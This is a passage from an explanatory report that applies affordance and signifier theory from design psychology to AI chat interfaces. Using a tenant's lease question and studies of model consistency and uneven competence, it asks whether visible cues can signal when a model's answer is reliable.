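# Perceived and actual affordances in AI chat interfaces: can interface cues show users when a model is reliable?

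## What an affordance is and what a chat window shows

An affordance is an action that an object or environment makes possible for a particular agent, whether or not the agent notices it. A chair affords sitting to an adult, but a closed glass door does not afford walking through, even if the way looks clear. A perceived affordance is an action that a user believes to be possible and useful, rightly or wrongly. The concept of affordance comes from the psychology of vision in the 1970s. Designers of doors, stoves and screens later developed the idea of perceived affordance from it, holding that a well-made thing looks as though it does what it actually does. That principle is hard to apply to AI chat systems because the action that matters most to the user is relying on an answer, and an answer can look the same whether or not it can be relied on.

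Suppose a tenant asks a chat assistant how much notice a tenant must give to end a lease. The answer gives a number of days, explains in two short paragraphs how to count them, and lists what the letter to the landlord should contain. Its tone is friendly and confident. The window also shows a link to a housing advice site, a badge indicating that the system searched the web, the model's name, and a grey line warning that the assistant can make mistakes. These are all cues. A cue is anything a user can see in the answer or interface and use to judge reliability, which here means the probability that the model's answer to a given question is right. The tenant cannot see whether the number of days is correct for this city, kind of lease and year, and the window might look the same if the number came from a neighboring jurisdiction.

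The reason is how a language model, the program behind the chat window, produces text. The program splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network with billions of internal numbers, set during training, computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. They then train it to favour answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly, which produces much of the orderly, helpful tone. Many systems also search the web or write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they add the search results and reasoning to the text and continue it by the same procedure.

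Each probability in this procedure belongs to a token, and none of them is the probability that the finished claim is true. Training has covered a great deal of tenancy advice, so the form of such an answer comes out right almost every time: a number of days goes here, a list of requirements there. The particular number is another matter. If the training text or the search results gave it often and consistently, the likeliest number is probably correct. If they gave it rarely, or in conflicting versions, the procedure still puts a plausible number in the same place, in an equally well-made sentence. So grammar, tone and layout stay good when the fact is bad, while the chance of a right answer changes from one question to the next. (Developers can extract rough signals of doubt from the network, but an ordinary answer does not display them.)

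### Gibson's affordances

*The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of the American psychologist Gibson's 1979 book on his "ecological" approach to vision, uses "affordance", a noun he made up, for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance is a relation between an agent and an environment. In Gibson's leading example, the ground supports a standing animal if its surface is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but support depends on their values relative to the animal. Water, for example, holds up a water bug but not a heavy land animal. Similarly, a seat has to be about knee-high, which is lower for a child than for an adult, and a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

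An affordance also does not change when the agent's wishes change. Gibson made this point against the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who thought that a postbox had its inviting character only for someone with a letter to post. For Gibson, the postbox always affords letter-mailing to any letter-writer in a community with a postal system, and a person holding a letter merely feels its attraction more. Similarly, whether acting on that number of days will properly end the lease depends on the tenant, the law and the answer, and is settled before the tenant forms any opinion of the answer.

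Gibson's more radical claim was that people perceive affordances directly, without adding meaning to what they sense. The standard account holds that people receive sensations and then use memory and inference to give them meaning. Some features of the structure of light reaching the eye stay constant as the observer moves, and Gibson called these invariants. In his account, some combinations of invariants specify an affordance, so by seeing the layout of a surface, a person sees that it will bear weight. He took the existence of affordances as settled, and for him the central question was whether light contains the information needed to perceive them.

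James Gibson knew that perception could fail, and his two main examples both involve glass. In the "visual cliff" experiments of 1960, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a sturdy glass sheet over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not go out on it, although it would have held them. An adult makes the opposite error when he mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. In both cases, the light reaching the eye indicated air where there was glass. James Gibson remarked that a little dirt on the door would have saved the man. A chat window presents a severe form of the glass-door problem, because a right answer and a wrong one can look nearly the same on the screen. Most of the cues that designers add to chat are meant to make the difference visible, as dirt does on glass. Gibson thought that people can usually perceive the basic affordances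 of their surroundings directly and without much learning, but he admitted that some cases are harder, such as a politician who sounds helpful but is really a demagogue.

Gibson's followers still disagree about whether an affordance exists when no information specifies it. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a psychology blog's rereading of the chapter, concludes that an affordance must exist independently of the organism and that there must also be information for it. A commenter objected that affordances and patterns in the light are separate things, and that only some patterns specify some affordances. The blogger answered that a property nobody can perceive may affect action, as a change in friction underfoot does, without being an affordance. On the blogger's reading, "this answer is safe to act on" would often not be an affordance, because nothing visible specifies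 it. Design writers have mostly needed the commenter's reading, because they want to discuss possibilities that users miss, and this report uses it too. *The Case for Design Affordances* (Koutamanis, 2026) surveys accounts of affordances as properties of the environment, as properties of the whole animal-environment system, and as relations between abilities and features. It finds none that the whole field accepts, so neither side can appeal to an agreed definition.

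### Norman's change of meaning, and his two corrections

Donald Norman, an engineer turned cognitive psychologist, brought the word "affordance" into design with his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* and changed its meaning. His definition covers the "perceived and actual properties of the thing" together, and in an endnote he describes affordances as resulting from "mental interpretation of things, based on our past knowledge and experience". In *Affordances*, McGrenere and Ho (2000) compare this definition with Gibson's, using the example of a door that has neither handle nor plate. For Gibson, the door affords opening as long as the person in front of it can open it. In Norman's 1988 usage, the affordance exists only if something visible signals how the door opens and the person has learned to read the signal.

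The change left the field with one word for two things. McGrenere and Ho reviewed nineteen papers on human-computer interaction, most of them from the field's main conference. Eight used "affordance" in Gibson's sense, six used it in Norman's, and five fitted neither. The sample is small, but Norman had already reached a similar conclusion. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999), he blamed himself for the confusion, explaining that he had been writing about perceived affordances all along and would change the word throughout in a revised edition.

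Norman argues that a computer user with a mouse can already click on every pixel of the screen, so a designer who draws an icon does not add the possibility of clicking. The icon marks a place where clicking does something. In a shorter essay, *Affordances and Design*, he wrote that what matters is whether the user perceives that clicking there is a meaningful and useful thing to do. Relying on a chat answer is similar. The tenant can copy any number from any answer into a letter, but whether doing so achieves anything varies from answer to answer. The affordance worth discussing is therefore successful reliance, which means acting on the answer and having it turn out right.

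Norman distinguished affordances from several other things that designers had been calling by that name, all of which have counterparts in chat. Feedback is what the system shows in response to an action, such as the words that appear one after another once the user presses send. A convention is a learned rule that a community shares. Blue underlined text, for example, means a link only to people who have learned that it does. Norman classed conventions as cultural constraints, which people can ignore, unlike physical constraints. A cursor that turns into a hand over a link is a convention, while a mouse button that locked everywhere else would be a physical constraint because it would change what the user can do. Norman wrote that designers have to watch people to find out whether they share a convention, because argument will not settle it. The conceptual model is the user's picture of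 what the thing is and how it works, which Norman considered the most important part of a design and the hardest to get right. A tenant who pictures the assistant looking up the rule on an official page will treat the number of days differently from one who pictures a program predicting text, even though both see the same window.

In 2008 Norman shifted the emphasis again. *Signifiers, not affordances*, his column for ACM Interactions, introduces the signifier, which is any perceivable sign, deliberate or accidental, from which people infer what they can do or what is happening. In his main example, a traveller runs on to a railway platform and infers that the train has not come yet if people are milling about, or that it has gone if the platform is empty. The crowd is an accidental signifier, and the inference works better in a small town with occasional trains than in a city where many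 trains share a platform. Norman accepted that signifiers are "often useful, but of mixed reliability". The example illustrates much of the difficulty with chat, because an empty platform looks the same in both places but is weaker evidence in the city, and the traveller cannot tell that by looking at the platform.

Norman also held that it makes no difference to the person reading a sign whether anyone intended it. A flag shows the wind's direction whether an airport put it up to do so or a town hall put it up out of pride. In a chat window, the warning line is deliberate and the length of an answer is mostly a by-product, but a user may treat both as signs. Accidental signs can also disappear when the medium changes. The thickness of the unread pages shows the reader of a paper book how much of the story remains, but an e-reader lacks this sign unless its designer replaces it. Written advice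 from an acquaintance comes with slips, hesitations and perhaps a delay while the acquaintance looks something up, which all help a little in judging how far to trust it. A chat answer either lacks these signs or shows them for other reasons.

Signs can mislead. Norman (2013), in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the opening chapter of his revised book, describes a row of rubber pipes that seemed to block a service road in a park. Ordinary drivers stayed out, but those who knew the pipes were rubber drove over them. The same chapter describes the reverse case, a London hotel sink that Norman could not drain until he learned at the front desk that he had to push on the stopper. By 2013 he was telling designers that signifiers matter more to their work than affordances do. Norman (2015), in *Affordances*, a commentary for an engineering journal, adds that this is especially true on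 screens, where there may be little or no physical device to provide affordances.

The changes of vocabulary reflect a disagreement that Gibson and Norman never resolved. Gibson insisted that people pick up affordances without interpretation. Norman, who recalls arguing with him about it, insisted that the brain has to interpret what the senses receive. Matei (2020), in *What is affordance theory and how can it be used in communication*, points out that "perceived" in Norman's phrase really means something like "inferred", and concludes that features on a screen work as symbols whose meanings people learn. An account of chat in which users infer how far to trust an answer from its tone, its links or a percentage is therefore much closer to Norman's view than to Gibson's. It still keeps Gibson's distinction between what the answer lets the user do, which does not depend on what the user thinks,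 and whether anything the user can see specifies it.

### Gaver's grid

In *Technology Affordances*, Gaver (1991) distinguishes between whether a person can perform an action and whether the available information suggests it. Each can be true or false, which gives four cases.

| Case | Physical example | On-screen example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance: the action is possible and information suggests it | A vertical handle on a door that pulls open (Gaver) | A button that looks raised and responds to a click (Gaver) |
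| Hidden affordance: the action is possible but no available information reveals it | A door that blends into a panelled room (McGrenere and Ho) | An obscure typed command such as "ls -la" at an empty prompt (McGrenere and Ho) |
| False affordance: information suggests the action but it is not possible | The same vertical handle on a locked door (Gaver) | Blue underlined text that links to nothing |
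| Correct rejection: the action is not possible and nothing suggests it | A blank wall, which nobody tries to walk through | Dragging a scroll box sideways out of its vertical shaft (Gaver) |

Chat answers fall into the same four cases if the action is successfully relying on the answer. A right answer that looks trustworthy is a perceptible affordance, and a right answer that the user has no visible reason to trust is a hidden affordance. A wrong answer that looks trustworthy is a false affordance. A wrong answer that looks wrong leads to a correct rejection, and the user goes elsewhere.

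The grid also shows why some repairs fail. If a designer makes every answer look more authoritative, some right answers move from hidden to perceptible, but some wrong answers move from correct rejection to false affordance. A stronger warning under every answer pushes both groups back. Only a cue that differs between right and wrong answers can improve one column without worsening the other, and the strength of that difference is the cue's validity.

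McGrenere and Ho dislike the name "false affordance". They argue that the affordance is absent and the information about it is false, which is how Gibson described such cases. Their logic is right, although the name has stuck. It splits the designer's work into two jobs. Designing what a thing can do determines its usefulness, while designing the information that specifies what it can do contributes to its usability. They complained that the field had attended to usability at the expense of usefulness. In chat, a developer can train a model to give more right answers and can separately change what the user sees around those answers. Doing one job well does not guarantee the other. For example, if a model becomes more accurate but the cues stay the same, its remaining errors still look like its correct answers.

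They also thought Norman had defined real affordances on a computer too narrowly, as pointing, touching and clicking. They argued that a word processor affords editing and a scroll bar affords scrolling, even though people recognise the scroll bar by convention. In their view, any function the user can invoke is an affordance. By that standard, a chat assistant has an enormous number of affordances, and nearly all of them are hidden, because an empty text box shows about as little of them as a command prompt does.

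Yes-or-no questions are a simplification, and McGrenere and Ho proposed to replace them with two continuous scales, one for how easily a user can perform the action and one for how clear the information about it is. They drew on the psychologist William Warren's work on stairs. Warren took the ratio

π = R / L

where R is the height of a step and L is the length of the climber's leg. At one value of π the climb costs the least energy, and above another, critical value nobody can climb the stair on two legs. Both values held for short and tall climbers alike. More recent work, which Koutamanis reviews, goes further and treats an affordance as a probability that a given person will succeed at the action. That suits chat well, since reliability is a probability too. The comparison breaks down at one place, though. The climber can see the height of the step, and Gaver cites a study by Warren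 in which people judged accurately by eye which stairs they could climb. Nothing in the chat window plays the part of the step.

### Signs tied by cause and signs tied by convention

Gaver also had terms for the difference between signs that track what they represent and signs that need not. *The SonicFinder, An Interface That Uses Auditory Icons* (Gaver, 1989) describes sounds he added to the file system of an Apple computer, and sorts signs by how they connect to what they represent. A symbolic sign is arbitrary and depends on convention. A metaphorical sign relies on some similarity. An iconic sign, which he elsewhere calls "nomic", looks or sounds as it does because of a causal connection to the thing it represents.

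Gaver's example is deleting a file. A symbolic display might put an "x" on the file's icon and play a distinctive tone, and users would have to learn what each meant. A metaphorical display might fade the icon and let a sound die away, which suggests disappearance, though papers on a real desk do not fade. In the nomic display, the user drags the icon to a trash can and hears a crash. Gaver expected nomic signs to need the least training because people already know how events in the world look and sound. He based this on theory and had not yet run formal user tests. *Extracting meaning from sound*, a later study of his proposal, gives a simpler example of a nomic sign. An object's size determines the frequency of the sound it makes, so the frequency indicates the size. Understanding a symbolic pairing takes an extra step of learning.

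Gaver also counted the shading that makes an on-screen button look raised as nomic. The shading has a lawful connection with the appearance of depth, but not with whether the program will respond, since a programmer can draw the same shading around a part of the screen that does nothing. Gaver partly acknowledged this by saying that the graphics inform users about affordances if what they convey corresponds to the attributes of the system that matter for the action. Someone has to maintain that correspondence. Gaver also noted that people already used noises to monitor their machines, listening to the disk drive to learn whether the computer was reading data properly and to the printer for a paper jam. No designer had added those sounds, and they were good evidence because the working of the machine produced them.

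This suggests testing any cue in a chat window by asking whether it would have looked different if the answer had been wrong. The grey warning line fails completely because it appears under every answer. The web search badge appears because the system ran a search, but a search can return the wrong jurisdiction's rules. A confident tone comes largely from training on how answers should sound. A percentage beside the answer may pass, depending on how the system produces it. Users can rarely run the test themselves because they see one answer at a time, not the one the system would have given instead. A sign that works by convention can still be dependable if someone maintains the link between it and the facts, as a port authority does with storm signals. It becomes a problem when users treat such a sign as a direct physical effect of what it indicates, like the noise of the disk drive.

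### Tools, cultures and moving targets

In *Affordances in HCI*, a 2012 conference paper, Kaptelinin and Nardi argue that Gibson's theory explains well how animals perceive their natural surroundings but cannot be extended into a theory of how people use technology. They see even the return to Gibson that McGrenere and Ho recommended as a departure from his theory, since Gibson cared about how animals perceive affordances and not about usefulness for its own sake. They propose keeping the notion of an action possibility but rebuilding it on the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which people act on the world through tools that their culture has developed and taught them to use.

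On this view, a tool's handling affordances are what a person can do with it, such as grip a knife by the handle, and its effecter affordances are what it can do to another object, such as cut it with the blade. One can be clear when the other isn't. In one of the paper's examples, a dialogue box has checkboxes and buttons that are obvious to operate, but the effects of choosing them are not. A chat assistant is an extreme case. Almost anyone can type a question and press send, but that ease gives a tenant no information about the effecter side, which is what happens to the lease when they act on the reply.

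Kaptelinin and Nardi also describe learning affordances, features that help people learn to use a tool, such as tooltips, help screens and standard icons. Shoelaces work well but have no learning affordances, so someone has to teach children to tie them. Users of a chat assistant have to learn both how to phrase a request and when to believe the reply, and it is harder to build help with the second into the tool.

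Their strongest objection is that direct perception requires a stable relationship between the actor and the environment. If that relationship lasts long enough, people with extensive practice can see almost immediately what objects allow, as skilled chess players do when they look at a board. Modern surroundings often change too quickly for that, and chat is an especially hard case. Developers can replace the model without changing the window, and the same model can be dependable on one question and poor on the next while its typeface and tone stay the same.

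## Why reliability that varies from question to question is hard to show

A chat box accepts any question, much as a screen accepts a click on any pixel. In *Affordance, Conventions, and Design*, Norman (1999) wanted users to see that a click is useful and has "a known outcome". Chat does not make the outcome known. A button marked Print does the same thing every time, so users only have to learn once what it does. Sending a question always produces an answer, but the answer may be right one time and wrong the next. A tenant who gets a good answer about deposits still knows little about whether the model will be right about notice periods.

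Norman also described how designers can prevent useless clicks by making the cursor appear only at spots that respond, as many computer forms accept characters only in designated fields. The equivalent in chat would be a box that accepted only questions the model would answer correctly. To build it, a developer would have to know which questions those are before the model answers them. Systems that decline some questions partly achieve this, but they are limited by how well they can estimate when they are about to be wrong.

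Whether an answer is worth relying on also depends on who is asking. Suppose the number of days in the tenant's answer has a 90% chance of being right. Someone who is merely curious loses almost nothing if it is wrong, while someone who posts the letter tomorrow may owe another month's rent. To put this in numbers, count acting on a right answer as a gain of 1, acting on a wrong one as a loss of α, and ignoring the answer as 0. If r is the probability that the answer is right, relying on it pays on average when r − α(1 − r) > 0, which is the same as

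r > α / (1 + α).

When a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold α for acting on an answer is a 50% chance that it is correct. If the harm is nine times the benefit, α rises to 90%, and at ninety-nine times it is 99%. α is lower for a user who can easily check the answer, because they can catch an error by looking at the lease before they send the letter. So, as with Gibson's seat, the same answer can be safe for one person to act on and unsafe for another because of their situations rather than their wishes.

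### The locked door

The closest physical comparison is Gaver's example of a vertical handle on a locked door. The handle correctly shows how the door opens, but it looks the same whether or not the door is locked, because the handle and the bolt are separate parts. In much the same way, a model's answer can be fluent whether or not it is correct.

The comparison with a door handle fails because a person can test a handle immediately. Gaver used the term "sequential affordances" for cases where acting on one affordance produces information about the next. Someone who grasps a pivoting handle feels it turn, then pulls and finds out whether the door opens. The test takes a second and does no harm. A tenant who relies on a wrong number in a letter gets no sign of the error when sending it, and the landlord's objection may arrive weeks later. If the wrong fact went into an essay instead, the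 writer may never hear an objection.

Visitors can also learn which doors in a building are locked, because the doors stay the same from day to day. Chat users have a harder time learning where a model is reliable, because nearly every question is new, and a model that answers a question correctly in the morning may get the same question wrong in the afternoon.

The bolt on a public lavatory door also turns a dial on the outside from green to red, so people can see whether the door is locked. A chat system has no part that both makes an answer right and changes what the user sees. Whether the number of days is right depends on tenancy law, which is outside the system, so a designer who wants a similar dial has to connect it to something inside the system that only correlates with being right.

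### What a constant cue can convey

Write x for a question, r(x) for the probability that the model answers it correctly, and c(x) for the cue that the user sees with the answer. A user who has only the cue to go on can do no better than estimate

E[ r(x) | c(x) = c ],

which is the average of r over all the questions that come with that same cue. If the cue is identical for every x, as the grey warning line is, this is simply the average over all questions, or average accuracy. Better wording does not change that, and neither does a precise figure.

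Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 80% of a user's questions, but only 30% of the time on the other 20%. Its average accuracy is 82%, and a badge showing that number would be accurate. If a right answer is worth +1 to the user and an error −9, the user needs 90% accuracy to break even. Relying on every answer therefore loses an average of 0.80 per question, while relying on none gains 0. With the same model and a cue that separated the two groups, the user would rely on answers only in the first group and gain 0.40 per question, averaged over all questions.

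A standard identity shows how much of the variation a cue brings out:

Var(r) = Var( E[r | c] ) + E[ Var(r | c) ].

The first term on the right is the part of the variation in reliability that a user could read from the cue, and the second is the part that the cue doesn't show. The first term is zero if the cue is constant, or if it changes from answer to answer for reasons unrelated to correctness. The changing cue is worse in practice because it looks informative.

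Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with a high jumper in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts is little help in predicting the next one, whereas knowing that the athlete can clear two metres helps a great deal if the height of the bar is also known. They conclude that a weaker system whose failures follow identifiable demands is easier to put to work than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. They propose rating test items for the demands they make on 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory, and using a system's results to estimate what level of each demand it can handle. The resulting scores help an organisation choose tasks to pilot, but they do not show whether the system will succeed on a particular question, and a person typing into a chat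 window cannot see what demands their question makes on the system.

The user also can't find the bar by experimenting with the input. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that uses a points score to decide which chest-pain patients to fast-track: one point for an abnormal heart tracing, one for raised troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), half a point for being over 65, and minus one for a clear cause outside the heart. Patients with two points or more are fast-tracked. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points. If the troponin result comes back raised, the total becomes 2.5 and the decision changes, and the staff can see why. Later the clinic adds a chat assistant. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that it depends on the overall picture. A transparent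 score can still make bad decisions, but because its rules are fixed, people can count its errors for each type of case. Open-ended chat gives the user no fixed structure for doing this.

### Repeated runs, rewording and updates

The reliability r(x) is a probability partly because the same model can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. (They use "reliability" for a bundle of properties that includes consistency, so their scores are not estimates of r.) They ran the models as agents, programs that take several steps and use tools, on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each model tried each task five times. Where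 the model allowed it, they turned off the random choice among likely tokens, so the variation that remained came from sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their consistency score for the task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents take many steps, and runs can diverge at each one, so answers to a single chat question may well vary less. Still, a user who asks once sees only one answer, and a right answer doesn't show whether the model would be right every time or only 60% of the time.

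Wording adds a second source of variation. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each task five ways without changing its meaning, and models differed widely in how sensitive they were to the paraphrasing. Many models handled deliberately broken tools better than reworded instructions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another test of agents, treats the two sources as separate because an agent can give consistent results on one phrasing and do poorly on an equivalent one. According to the paper, ordinary users paraphrase, reorder their conditions, add irrelevant context and correct themselves halfway through. Two tenants with the same lease and the same problem can therefore have different values of r because they word their questions differently.

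When a developer replaces the model in an update, every value of r(x) may change, some of them downwards, and a user's sense of where the old model was strong may no longer apply. Prunty and colleagues give this as a reason not to base deployment decisions on human judgements of what models can do, which go out of date quickly.

### Guessing one answer from another

Without a cue that tracks r(x), people fall back on extrapolation. They see the model handle one question and infer how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function and write it

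b(x | x′, f),

a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its response to another question x′.

The function matters because people choose what to use a model for. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions, p(x). In use, the questions follow a distribution h(x | f) that depends on what people believe about the model. With t(x, f(x)) equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two scores are

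benchmark: Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))  in use: Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x)).

A model that gets right everything a second model does, and more, can never do worse on a fixed benchmark, but it can do worse in use. In one example, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users judge A correctly and give it only arithmetic. They see B handle multivariable calculus, conclude that it can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

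If the three kinds of question come up equally often, then out of every three questions A's users get one right answer and don't ask the other two, while B's users get two right answers and one wrong one. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as −α, A's users score 1 and B's users score 2 − α. The stronger model, B, therefore leaves its users worse off only when α is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

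To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements through the survey site Prolific. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law to logic puzzles. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small, older language model, to find pairs that would change estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds of the survey.

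Belief changes followed a pattern. On held-out pairs, BERT distinguished those that changed beliefs from those that did not with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that people would revise their view more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). The models' strengths did not always fit the pattern. After seeing Llama-2 70B, the largest open model in the comparison, calculate an economic quantity correctly, respondents thought it more likely to solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem.

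Finally, the researchers compared eight models by how well estimated human beliefs matched what each model got right. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who need only 50% confidence, but lowest (0.379) for users who need 99%. This result is the source of the claim that a stronger model can do worse in use, but it should be read with care. At the 99% threshold, the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and at 90% GPT-4 was still ahead. The beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single earlier answer. The score also adjusts for how often each model errs, so at 99% it depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model's wrong answers and gives no credit for making fewer errors. The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim, that people would have trusted GPT-4's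 errors slightly more than those of weaker models because its correct answers had made them more confident in it generally.

### A model of uneven knowledge

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, asks what unevenness costs a user who cannot see it. ("Jagged intelligence" is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for performance that varies sharply between tasks.) Gans, an economist, puts all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer wanders randomly along the line as a Brownian motion, so that answers to nearby tasks are alike and answers to distant ones can differ a lot. The AI has the right answer at scattered points, which fall at random with average density λ. Between two such points it interpolates as well as anyone could. For a task x between known points a and b, its expected squared error is

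σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a),

which is zero at the known points and largest midway between them. Here σ²(x) does the job of r(x) in reverse: the higher it is, the less dependable the answer. A user gains 1 − σ²(x)/q from relying on the answer and 0 from ignoring it. The number q is the user's tolerance for error, high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch and low when they are not.

The first result is that averages overstate the AI's reliability. Gans compares its knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with spans that alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long, sagging spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are randomly scattered, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the typical gap, which doubles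 the expected error from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). A benchmark that samples each region of knowledge once, whatever its size, will understate the error users face.

A user who cannot see σ²(x) has to rely on the AI for everything or for nothing, and relying on it pays only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

A user who can see σ²(x) relies on an answer only when σ²(x) ≤ q, and gets some benefit however sparse the knowledge is. Gans calls this user "calibrated"; in the notation above, the user has a perfect c(x). At the threshold where blind reliance has no value, the formulas imply that the calibrated user relies on the AI for roughly three tasks in five and gets about a third of the value of an AI that never errs.

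Scaling, meaning a higher λ, reduces errors but leaves them just as uneven. If the builders double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. Below the threshold, a user who can't see σ²(x) gains nothing from a slightly better model, because the sensible choice is still not to use it. Well above the threshold, seeing σ²(x) matters less as the model improves.

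In the basic model, scale does not change the unevenness because new knowledge is assumed to land at random. Gans relaxes this assumption later in the paper, where the expected error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ). CV measures how irregular the gaps are, from 0 for perfectly even spacing to 1 for random spacing. Closing the worst gaps can therefore cut the error by up to half without raising the average density, λ. Developers aim training data at known weaknesses, so real unevenness could shrink faster than the basic model implies. The model is an argument about incentives, and finding out how uneven real systems are requires measuring them.

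### How uneven current models are

The idea of a jagged frontier comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. As Gans sums it up, AI substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The models in that experiment are long obsolete, and many of the tasks they failed would be easy for models now.

The best current evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026). It contains 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right every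 time, across repeated runs and related prompts, the average for those five fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Yet they succeeded at least once in every family. Their failures were scattered among questions the same models could also get right, so they did not point to a kind of question that users could learn to avoid.

The test has two limits. The researchers chose prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, so the results are a poor guide to how often everyday questions go wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. A tenant who types a question about a lease is more likely to get a correct answer than one who uploads a photograph of it.

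Models show the same weakness when reading clocks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time. People managed 90.1%, according to R&D World. Nobody would have predicted such a low clock score from the Olympiad result, though the clock figure dates from the spring and newer models may do better.

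It is less clear why models are uneven. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) think that models improve where training data and tests are plentiful and stall where they are scarce. They also think that people leave few written traces of some abilities, such as monitoring their own work. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for the board and the draggable pieces, but most often filled the board with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the endgames worked.

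*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a smaller problem in which every step is known. The researchers trained a network to predict the next board of numbers in a series, which depends on sums over the current board and on a setting carried over from earlier boards. The network learned a patchy version of the sums while learning to predict, and the gaps explained some, but not all, of its failures. Nobody has a comparable list of the intermediate steps that a question requires of a large chat model, so nobody can work out r(x) by checking which steps the model has mastered.

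### Whether rising accuracy solves the problem

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep setting harder ones. They accept that a perfect model would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. Such a model would need no reliability cues, so this problem may not last if models keep improving. Until then, two models with equal accuracy can be very different to use. Users can learn to avoid the tasks a model fails on if those tasks stay the same, but not if they change with each run.

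Their measurements over two years of releases tend to support this. Accuracy rose a good deal, but their overall reliability score rose only a little, moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched the share of tasks they got right. Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A model can be well calibrated just by reporting its average accuracy every time, which doesn't help a user judge whether a particular answer is right.

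Mineault and colleagues find a similar stability in how success falls off as tasks get longer. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours of human work. The length they complete 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of the 50% length throughout, so the range over which success falls from 80% to 50% has not narrowed in proportion. For Mythos, that range runs from roughly 3 to 16 hours.

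Rarer errors are also harder to flag. Suppose a cue flags 80% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, two thirds of the flagged answers are wrong and the flag is worth heeding. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, only about one flagged answer in seven is wrong, and users have good reason to start ignoring the flag. Users are also less likely to learn from experience that the model can be wrong, because it is mainly seeing errors that changes people's minds. At 98% accuracy, two users in three will see no error in their first twenty questions.

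But the same arithmetic supports the optimists on the most important measure, the share of all answers that are wrong and unflagged, which falls from 4% to 0.4%. That is low enough for a user with little at stake to stop looking at cues altogether, as Gans's model predicts for anyone well above the threshold. Rising accuracy therefore shrinks the problem, starting with low-stakes questions. The problem persists where one error does more harm than dozens of right answers do good, and people are likely to bring more questions of that sort to a model as they come to trust it.

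## Measuring whether belief follows reliability

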